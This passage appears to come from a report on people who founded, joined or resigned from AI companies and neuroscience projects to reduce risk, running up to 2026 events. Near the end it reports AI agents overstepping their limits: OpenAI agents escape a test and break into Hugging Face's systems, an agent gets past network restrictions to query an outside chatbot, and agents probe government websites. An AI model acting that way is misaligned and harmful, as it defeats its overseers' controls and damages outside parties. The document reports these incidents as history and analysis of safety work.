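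Attempts to simulate brains have not settled the question. In 2013 the European Union began the billion-dollar Human Brain Project, which included expanding an existing effort to simulate brain tissue in realistic detail. Eight years later, Fairhall (2021) wrote in *In Silico* that nobody could yet satisfactorily explain basic brain functions such as memory.

### Steven Byrnes and the study of motives

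Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, works at the Astera Institute on neuroscience and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He thinks dangerous AI could arrive well before anyone fully understands the brain. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished*, he argued that understanding the brain well enough to build "brain-like AGI" is far easier than understanding it completely. An engineer can train a network to recognise images without knowing what each connection does. Similarly, someone who knew the brain's main learning rules could let a machine learn the rest.

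Byrnes divides the brain roughly into two parts. Large areas, including the cortex, learn almost everything a person knows. Older structures, such as the hypothalamus, contain evolved drives and reflexes. These make some things feel good and others bad, which influences what the person ends up wanting. A company that copied only the learning areas would have to supply the drives itself. If it chose them badly, the system could be very capable but indifferent to people.

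In *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, Byrnes lists two possible ways to make such a system safe, "controlled AGI" and "social-instinct AGI". The second would give a machine something like the drives behind human kindness. Somebody first has to work out how those drives operate, which is why Byrnes studies how the brain produces motives. His list of work also includes a sketch of the neuroscience of human social instincts and an essay against the assumption that empathy would appear in a machine by default.

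Publishing such work is risky because it can also help people who want to build AGI. Suppose that, without a new paper, scientists would work out the brain's learning rules in 2040 and its social drives in 2045. For five years, companies could build brain-like AGI without knowing how to give it decent motives. A paper that brought the drives forward by three years and the learning rules by one would shorten that period to three years. Swapping those two effects would lengthen it to seven.

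By this reasoning, a cautious researcher would publish freely on motives and hold back new discoveries about learning. Byrnes has published a great deal on motives. His 15-part introduction also explains how the brain learns, which readers need to understand to follow the rest. But at least some of that material was already standard in AI, so publishing it probably revealed little. One example is temporal-difference learning, a way of learning to predict later rewards.

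The value of his work depends heavily on which kind of AI comes first. In an interview for Future of Life Institute's *Brain-like AGI and why it’s Dangerous* (2025), he discussed why brain-inspired methods might be the most plausible route to AGI. If companies build AGI with language models instead, a theory of human kindness may be less useful to them. Human social instincts also include envy and a taste for revenge, which an engineer would have to separate from compassion.

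Byrnes is closer to an entrant than Yuste or Bell, because he took up this research to reduce a danger. But a list of publications can't show whether other scientists changed direction because of him. To find out, one would need to find laboratories that began studying social drives, or withheld a result about learning, and ask them why.

### A field with many aims and funders

Yuste's meeting was about as large as the group that Esvelt helped assemble on gene drives, but it could not have represented everyone in neuroscience. Some neuroscientists study epilepsy or depression, while others build implants, map fly brains, or look for ideas that could improve AI. Demis Hassabis, for instance, trained as a neuroscientist before he co-founded DeepMind.

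Funding is just as scattered. Besides the American and European programmes, *Brain augmentation and neuroscience technologies* mentions national projects in Japan and Canada, and says Obama invited companies, charities, universities and state governments to join the American one. A neuroscientist turned down by one funder can apply to another. No meeting like Asilomar could bind them all, and it would be hard even to say what the participants should agree to pause, because the same recording method might help a paralysed patient move a robotic arm, let an employer monitor attention, and show an AI company how the cortex learns.

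This may explain why Yuste did better with legislators than he could have done with funders or laboratories. A parliament can regulate headset sales without the consent of the inventors, but nobody has similar authority over what neuroscientists choose to investigate. A newcomer like Byrnes can therefore pursue a neglected question without asking permission, but there is no position he could seek that would let him redirect everyone else.

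## Case histories of AI companies founded or joined to make AI safer

Several founders of AI companies were worried about the technology from the beginning, whereas most of the leading biologists and neuroscientists became worried after they had entered their fields. The founders wanted to influence the technology, for example by owning a laboratory, sitting on its board or writing its rules. They are the clearest examples in these case histories of people who entered a field to reduce its dangers.

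However, the available records are worse than those on the physicists because AI companies keep their minutes and contracts private. Much of what outsiders know comes from leaks, lawsuits and people with a stake in the story. Even *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a 480-page history of DeepMind, relied on close access to the man it is mainly about.

### DeepMind's terms with Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. A year later Legg told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk" for the century.

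Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million. The founders used their leverage in the sale to ask for limits on how Google could use their technology. Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology, according to *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised* (2017), a Guardian article. Google also promised the founders that it would not use their work for military purposes. Three years after the sale, the Guardian was still asking what had happened to the board.

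DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would make them more independent of Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to one, and that a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group, one of the largest in AI research.

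That position lasted three years. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control and became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) reports that Legg still leads the technical teams on AGI safety and Suleyman runs Microsoft's AI division. In the same month, news came out that Google was moving a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into the department that handles lobbying and public policy. Some staff feared the team would lose its independence and become worse at spotting risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

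The promise about military work has not held either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the companies that gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Alex Turner, a researcher at DeepMind, tried to stop Google from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes taking the matter to Jeff Dean, then Alphabet's chief scientist, and drawing up a framework that nobody evaluated. Dean was sympathetic enough to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic in its own dispute with the Pentagon, but Google still signed the deal.

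DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power just before they sold the company to Google. Afterwards, Google owned DeepMind and decided what its own promises required, and nobody outside could enforce them. The essay *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* calls the sale "a cautionary tale". Hassabis now seems to want oversight that is independent of Google. The essay recounts that in 2026 he proposed a standards body within the American government to evaluate the most capable models before and after release.

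The founders may still have done some good. If they had refused to sell, Google might have built a similar group around people who had never thought about the risks, and Legg might not be leading a safety team with Google's resources. But the limits they asked for mostly failed.

### OpenAI and a seat on its board

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly because they did not trust Google to control AGI through DeepMind. They made it a nonprofit so that it could work for the benefit of humanity without having to earn a return for investors. In 2018 OpenAI published a charter in which it promised that if another careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it.

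In 2017, Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Joe Carlsmith later left for Anthropic, committed $30 million to OpenAI over three years. It openly used the grant to seek influence over a dangerous field, saying it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the extra money. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

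The grant soon mattered much less. Training large models cost more than donors were likely to give, and in 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take money from investors, with a cap on their returns. Microsoft promptly invested $1 billion, over 30 times as much as the grant. The nonprofit's board kept legal control of the company, so Karnofsky's seat formally carried more power than before, but the company now depended on Microsoft, which had no seat.

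OpenAI's board discussions are private, so outsiders can't tell which decisions, if any, Karnofsky changed. He left the board in 2021, the year his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, a specialist in AI policy who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. In November 2023, she and three other board members voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive.

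Critics of the grant argue that it lent a safety movement's credibility to a company that went on to accelerate AI. The $30 million probably made little difference to OpenAI's speed, given how much Microsoft was willing to invest, but the endorsement may have helped it recruit people who cared about safety. Whether that was good depends on what those people did there, and many of the most prominent left.

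### The departures that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei ran research at OpenAI, where he oversaw the development of the language model GPT-3. He and several colleagues thought OpenAI had become too commercial, so they left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 as a company more focused on safety.

Albert Hirschman warned that the people who care most about quality may leave first, which seems to fit OpenAI in 2021. But he was mostly thinking of members who take their business elsewhere, and Amodei's group founded a competitor. They gave up whatever influence they had over OpenAI's decisions for full control of a smaller company and the chance to influence OpenAI by example.

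Anthropic's founders also tried to avoid depending on one person's good intentions. The company is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a stated mission against profit. It created a trust whose members own no shares in the company but can appoint a growing number of the company's directors.

Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the spring of 2022 but used it for research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Like Leo Szilard's pact on fission, this restraint could delay only those who agreed to it, so one other laboratory was enough to make it pointless.

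### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. The board had six members, including Altman. The four who voted to remove him were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, the businessman Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples.

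OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Altman, but it lacked the support of the staff, the investors and Microsoft, which offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the firing. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

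The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023 because of a conflict between safety and speed, as people often say. A law firm that later investigated for OpenAI concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, because inaccurate information about safety could have led the board to distrust him.

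The employees also had a lot to lose. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed if most of the staff had left. Some may have signed because they admired Altman or because their colleagues had signed. The directors would have needed to explain themselves quickly and persuasively to people with strong reasons to disagree, but they made little effort to do so.

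So the board seat that Open Philanthropy had sought in 2017, even combined with a majority, did not let the directors remove Sam Altman. They might have succeeded if they had documented their complaints, warned Microsoft in advance and lined up a successor whom the staff respected. But those preparations were all ways of getting other people's consent, which suggests that the board's legal power was of little use without it.

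### The spread and revision of scaling policies

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, adopted in September 2023, is the best evidence that safety-minded founders changed the rest of the industry. It set thresholds of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and listed the safeguards Anthropic would need before it trained or released a model that crossed them. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause. OpenAI published its own version in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

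Anthropic's example was probably not the only reason other AI companies wrote safety policies. The British government had asked the leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and Google DeepMind released its framework just before a second summit in Seoul. Anthropic probably deserves more credit for the form of these policies than for their existence.

The policies also affected what companies did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger filters against questions about weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it regularly tested its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and used its framework to decide on safeguards. These are the companies' own accounts. Still, a company is more likely to find a danger if it tests for it, and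 these steps would probably not all have happened on the same schedule without the people who wrote the policies.

None of these examples shows a company halting for long because of its policy. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Few companies have a significant lead in a close race, so the new condition may exclude most situations where a pause would matter. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish roadmaps for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

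Anthropic defends withdrawing its pledge by arguing that a careful company that stops alone lets careless ones set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it made the pledge. The pledge was valuable because it committed the company to a course of action for times when it had a lot to lose by stopping, and Anthropic withdrew it as those potential losses grew.

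OpenAI had already moved in this direction in April 2025, when it said that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. So Anthropic may have been following its rivals by then, and AI companies that copy each other's safety promises can also copy the exceptions. The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute still ranked Anthropic first, with an overall grade of C+.

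AI companies are still copying one another's safety commitments. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to control the pace of AI development and committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. It is too early to know what the evaluators will see or whether anyone will act on their findings.

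### Did the founders add competitors?

OpenAI's founders were reacting to Google's purchase of DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders were reacting to OpenAI. People who wanted to make AI safer therefore helped create at least three rival laboratories where there might have been one dominant one.

Google's 2026 reorganisation is some direct evidence for this charge. Love, Ghaffary and colleagues report in *Google shifts AI leadership to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* that Google concentrated control in California to gain momentum against Anthropic and OpenAI, after falling months behind schedule with its most powerful model. Google has pledged to spend up to $205 billion on equipment and buildings this year. Competition from companies founded for safety has thus pushed Google to move faster, and the same reorganisation took one of DeepMind's founders out of daily control.

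Anthropic replies that others would build powerful AI anyway, and that it is better if some of the leading developers care about safety. It also argues that a leading company can study the most capable models and set an example, an argument Carlsmith accepted, with reservations, when he joined.

The reply is strongest on research and example, since Anthropic does publish evidence about dangerous behaviour in its own models, and its rivals did adopt policies like its own. It is weaker on the claim that others would have done it anyway. They probably would have, but more slowly if Anthropic's staff had been working on something else, and the critics object precisely to the added speed. Nobody knows how much Anthropic sped up development or how much its example was worth, so anyone who is confident about the net effect is guessing about at least one of them.

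A comparison of Google with Anthropic suggests that founders keep more influence if they keep control. Anthropic also sought military work and won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million, but it insisted on limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Turner describes the Pentagon as trying to intimidate the company in the dispute over these limits. DeepMind's founders had asked for a much wider ban, but Suleyman later left, and Google could sign military contracts without the agreement of Hassabis and Legg, who still worked there.

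### What ten people could do

Most entrants will never found a company or sit on a board. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, considered their situation in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagined a company in a great hurry whose leaders talk vaguely about AI risk. Ten employees take seriously the possibility that the company's own systems will act against it, but the leaders don't. He thinks it quite plausible that some leading companies will have no more political will than this when the danger arrives.

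In a company where people can mostly start projects without asking, the ten have some freedom, but Shlegeris says it must be easier for the company to let them work than to fire them. The two main constraints are that their measures must use few resources and must not make anyone else's work harder, because an irritated colleague will get them removed. The ten can do complicated things within their own team but can ask very little of everybody else. He thinks that if they were thoughtful, they could still reduce the risk from the company substantially, especially if safety researchers elsewhere did work that they could use.

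Practitioners who commented on the essay thought Shlegeris was too optimistic about the budget. He had imagined the ten with 3% of the company's computing power. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt had argued for more than 1%, their share of a research staff of 1,000, because the ten could often justify a project on other grounds too, such as monitoring how staff use the company's models. A critic with experience at Google suggested 0.3%, since the company would expect less from their work than from other projects, but added that they could do useful work even with that.

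Another commenter thought 3% was probably more than OpenAI had offered in its best-known promise. In 2023 OpenAI said it would give a new safety team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. That is 5% a year of a fixed amount. If the company's computing power doubled every year, the team's share of the total would be

- 2.5% after one year
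- 1.25% after two years
- about 0.6% after three years
- about 0.3% after four years.

OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, before the period covered by the promise had ended. If a company that had publicly announced its concern would not maintain that support, an indifferent company is unlikely to offer more.

The critic's larger objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's work harder. In a company of over a thousand people, even finding out what another team is doing means interrupting someone, and engineers who have just got a system working don't want anyone to touch it. He later accepted that some measures would cause only minor trouble, so the disagreement is about how much they would burden colleagues. That affects what kind of person could succeed. Shlegeris agreed that some of the ten would need determination and political skill that are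 unusual among safety researchers. Ten researchers picked at random might therefore achieve very little.

The governance officer at the AI startup also found that colleagues preferred measures that helped them, and he had his managers' support, which the ten insiders Shlegeris describes would lack.

The scenario also suggests that an eleventh person at an indifferent company may do more than another one at Anthropic. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, but says his argument does not apply to Anthropic, where many others would try to put reasonable precautions in place. Work at an indifferent company is likely to be lonelier, though, and many people who left such companies told Shlegeris they had found working there very unpleasant.

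### How many staff work on safety

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have few full-time safety staff relative to their size. Olson (2026) tried to count them for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column. The companies would not give her numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news reports. According to Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at the four companies, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 staff.

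Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said the figures were too low but offered no others. Anthropic said the count of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number whose daily job is to reduce AI risks, because safety is part of the work of all its key teams. Anthropic may be right, since a search of public profiles will miss people. But Glass.ai counted generously, including temporary fellows and participants in bug bounty programs. It also included people working on harms such as psychosis in users, which Shlegeris's ten would not be doing.

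A stricter definition gives much lower figures. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that Google DeepMind has 30 full-time technical safety researchers and OpenAI has 15. The figures are rough, and some readers thought them too low. Google DeepMind has about 4,000 staff, so 30 would be under 1% of the total.

The share may also fall as the companies hire salespeople, even if their safety teams double in size over the same period. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that over about a year sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of open positions at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

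Headcounts are a poor measure of influence, though. Olson objects that one person wrote most of the 84-page document that sets out how Claude should behave. The same fact is encouraging for an entrant, because it shows that one employee has affected how a model behaves with millions of people. To have that kind of influence, an entrant needs a task that the company wants done and that few others can or will do.

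### Staff leverage when AI does more of the research

The staff who brought Altman back had power because OpenAI could not replace them. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that the same dependence can make companies safer. He says many employees want to do the right thing, and leaders fear that staff will leave if they decide they are working for the bad guys. He thinks objections from employees, journalists and campaigners have achieved a remarkable amount for the modest effort involved.

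Wiblin's own examples are less encouraging about employees' influence. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft law under which the federal government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary convinced a particular court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden much state regulation. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about the states after strong criticism, but the criticism Wiblin describes was mostly public, and he complains that the secrecy had made it hard for insiders to object earlier. At OpenAI, managers dismissed three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings. The company later referred to a serious breach of trust without saying what it was. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the dismissals were fair, but the case shows that safety researchers can be fired even when their skills are scarce.

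Any employee who is hard to replace also has leverage, whatever they want. Love and colleagues report that Google's researchers have been leaving for rivals and startups because they are frustrated with its competitive position. One of them, David Silver, raised $1.1 billion for a new company. These departures put pressure on Google to go faster. If most of the talented staff want to win, their bargaining power works against colleagues who want to slow down, as it did against OpenAI's board.

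All of this depends on companies needing people to do the research. A simple way to think about it is

Share of output lost = share of staff who leave × share of the work that needs people

If a tenth of a company's researchers resign and people are needed for all the work, the company loses about 10% of its output. If people are needed for only a tenth of the work, it loses 1% and may hardly notice.

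The companies' own figures suggest that the second factor could fall quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to ratings by its own models. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated research intern that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

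These figures don't yet mean that staff have lost a quarter of their leverage, because people still supervise the work that Claude leads. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, and its system needed human help with over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully. As long as every project needs a person, the second factor stays close to 100%, and a company loses more output than before when someone leaves. The remaining researchers' leverage could rise for a while, then drop once the systems need very little supervision.

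One commenter on Shlegeris's essay said that automation could let a company do its most important work with a tiny group of trusted people and keep it secret from everyone else. The company's leaders would choose the group and would have little reason to include anyone known for raising objections. Someone who takes a junior job now to have influence in ten years is assuming that the company will still need her then.

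## Case histories of AI researchers who warned the public

Since 2020, AI researchers who lost an argument inside their company have repeatedly taken it to the public, usually as they resigned. Their warnings are public and dated, so anyone can check what companies and governments did before and after each one.

### Timnit Gebru and Geoffrey Hinton

Timnit Gebru co-led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper about the risks of ever larger language models, such as their energy use, the prejudices they pick up from their training text, and readers' tendency to mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions and said she would arrange to leave if Google didn't meet them. In December Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had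 fired her.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. Google promised to change how it reviewed research, but two months later it also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader. The paper came out in March 2021, and the dispute probably helped make it one of the best-known criticisms of language models. Google kept building larger models anyway. It was slow to offer the public a chatbot, partly because it feared for its reputation, and the dispute may have added to that fear. If so, the effect didn't last, because Google released a chatbot within months of ChatGPT.

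Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, left Google in May 2023 at age 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. Later that month, he and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

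Hinton's reputation made the danger respectable to discuss, and governments took it up that year. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and thousands of people had already signed a letter calling for a six-month pause, so politicians would probably have become interested without him. No leading company slowed down. He also had less to lose than a younger researcher would have.

### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

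In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they led the "superalignment" team. The company had promised the team a large share of its computing power. Sutskever left politely, but Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, so their departure did not protect its work.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. When journalists published the terms, OpenAI withdrew them and released former employees from their promises.

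This is the clearest example of an AI researcher's protest changing what a company did. Documents showed the old terms, the demand was specific, and the reversal came within days. The change also required little of OpenAI, which gave up a contract clause and kept its research plans. It mainly benefited later critics, who could leave without having to choose between their shares and their freedom to speak.

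In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were still legal. They asked companies to allow criticism, set up anonymous channels to directors and regulators, and not retaliate against people who went public after those channels failed. The letter seems to have influenced legislators more than companies, since later bills try to close the legal gap it described.

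### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic, where he led research on safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026), he wrote that his team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", and mentioned bioterrorism among other dangers. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Scripps News quotes her calling users' conversations an unprecedented "archive of human candor". She feared that a business built on this archive would influence people in ways nobody could yet understand or prevent.

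Hitzig objected to a particular business decision that readers could judge, while Sharma described pressure in general terms, which gave outsiders little to check or demand. About two weeks after Sharma left, Anthropic published the new scaling policy that dropped its pledge to pause. The company must have been working on the policy before he left, so his resignation didn't cause the change, but it didn't prevent it either. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI changed its advertising plans because of Hitzig.

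### The employees' letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. They kept their jobs, so their employers still had to work with them.

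On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post reached over 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report in MPR News.

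Coxon had built models rather than safeguards, so he hardly counts as someone who joined the field to reduce its dangers, but he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a Wall Street Journal interview, reports that he found the company's efforts sincere. He had concluded that no company could develop such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat competitors. He was criticising a race that everyone could see and did not claim to expose hidden misconduct, although headlines called him a whistleblower.

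Unusually, people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that senior employees tend to be the most worried. Their agreement made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee, but it did not show that his forecast was right, since all three belonged to the same small community and probably shared many assumptions.

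### What the law protects

Someone who warns the public about an AI company can lose a job, money or a lawsuit. Confidentiality agreements are the hardest obstacle. A researcher can usually call her employer reckless without revealing a secret, but proving it may require test results or internal messages she has promised to keep private. The legally safest warnings are therefore often the vaguest, and the public cannot check them.

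Resigning to warn the public can also mean losing equity. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and Coxon left after four. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* notes that earlier critics had typically resigned after years, with their shares secure. Giving up his shares makes Coxon's sincerity easier to believe. He still had a financial interest because he holds shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company just as sharply. Whistleblower laws generally compensate people whose employers punish them, and would not restore shares that someone gives up by resigning voluntarily.

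California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids the largest AI developers to retaliate against employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It protects their reports to managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a danger from a "catastrophic" risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The act would probably not have protected Coxon, both because he trained models and because he addressed the public.

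Sayidali and colleagues consider the threshold too high. They imagine an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government. It is unclear whether current federal law would have protected her. SB 53 might not have either, since the attack killed nobody and nothing suggests it did a billion dollars of damage. A threshold is also difficult to apply in advance, when nobody knows how far an incident will spread.

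No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. They could report to their managers, the Justice Department or Congress, but the bill would not protect them for posting a warning on X. According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a company that retaliated could have to reinstate the worker and pay double the lost wages.

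Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley also tried to pass his own bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Bills expire when a Congress ends, so its supporters will have to start again if it does not pass, either on its own or within another bill, by early January 2027.

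### Cause and effect in September 2026

Within three weeks of Coxon's post, the head of Anthropic had called for the industry to slow down, OpenAI had paused training, and the White House had signed an agreement with six companies. The order of events supports crediting Coxon with only part of this.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| Late July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
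| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has paused some tests and training |
| 6 September | OpenAI's chief scientist calls for a coordinated slowdown |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman soon agrees |
| 15 September | Mark Zuckerberg suggests that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary |
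| 20 September | An OpenAI agent gets around network restrictions during training |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses much of the work on its most capable models |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |

Coxon's resignation cannot have caused the employees' letter, the August pauses or the appeal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, because all three came before 8 September. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem". Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that Pachocki asked for a slowdown and state intervention on 6 September. Amodei didn't need Coxon to suggest a slowdown either. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described a 38-page essay in which he warned of damage to civilisation, and around the same time he said at Davos that regulation should force the industry to slow down.

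What was new on 12 September was Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. Coxon may have hastened it, because an enormous audience had just read in his post and Hubinger's reply that Anthropic had no adequate plan. But Amodei's essay also set out proposals for coordination within the industry and between countries, and he had probably begun it before Coxon resigned. Its title echoes the July letter, which suggests he was answering 1,300 industry employees, including some of his own, at least as much as Coxon. Drafts and internal messages could settle the question, but they are private.

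According to the news agency ANI, Altman was responding to Amodei, and so was Elon Musk, the head of xAI, who posted "Dario is right". Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, pointed out that his company had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns. If Coxon influenced these rivals, it was probably mainly through Amodei.

The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump is further from anything Coxon wanted. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes its provisions for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and those measures do not limit how fast a company may work. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes Trump writing in September, about two weeks before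 the accord, that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Public alarm before an election may have made an agreement attractive to him, and the companies may have preferred it to a law, but these are guesses.

The cause of OpenAI's pauses is better documented. The company paused in August after discovering that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The September pause came 17 days after Coxon's post but at most five days after an agent got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI named that incident as the trigger, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to different incidents, in which agents had probed American government websites over the summer. Either way, the companies were reacting to what their systems had done.

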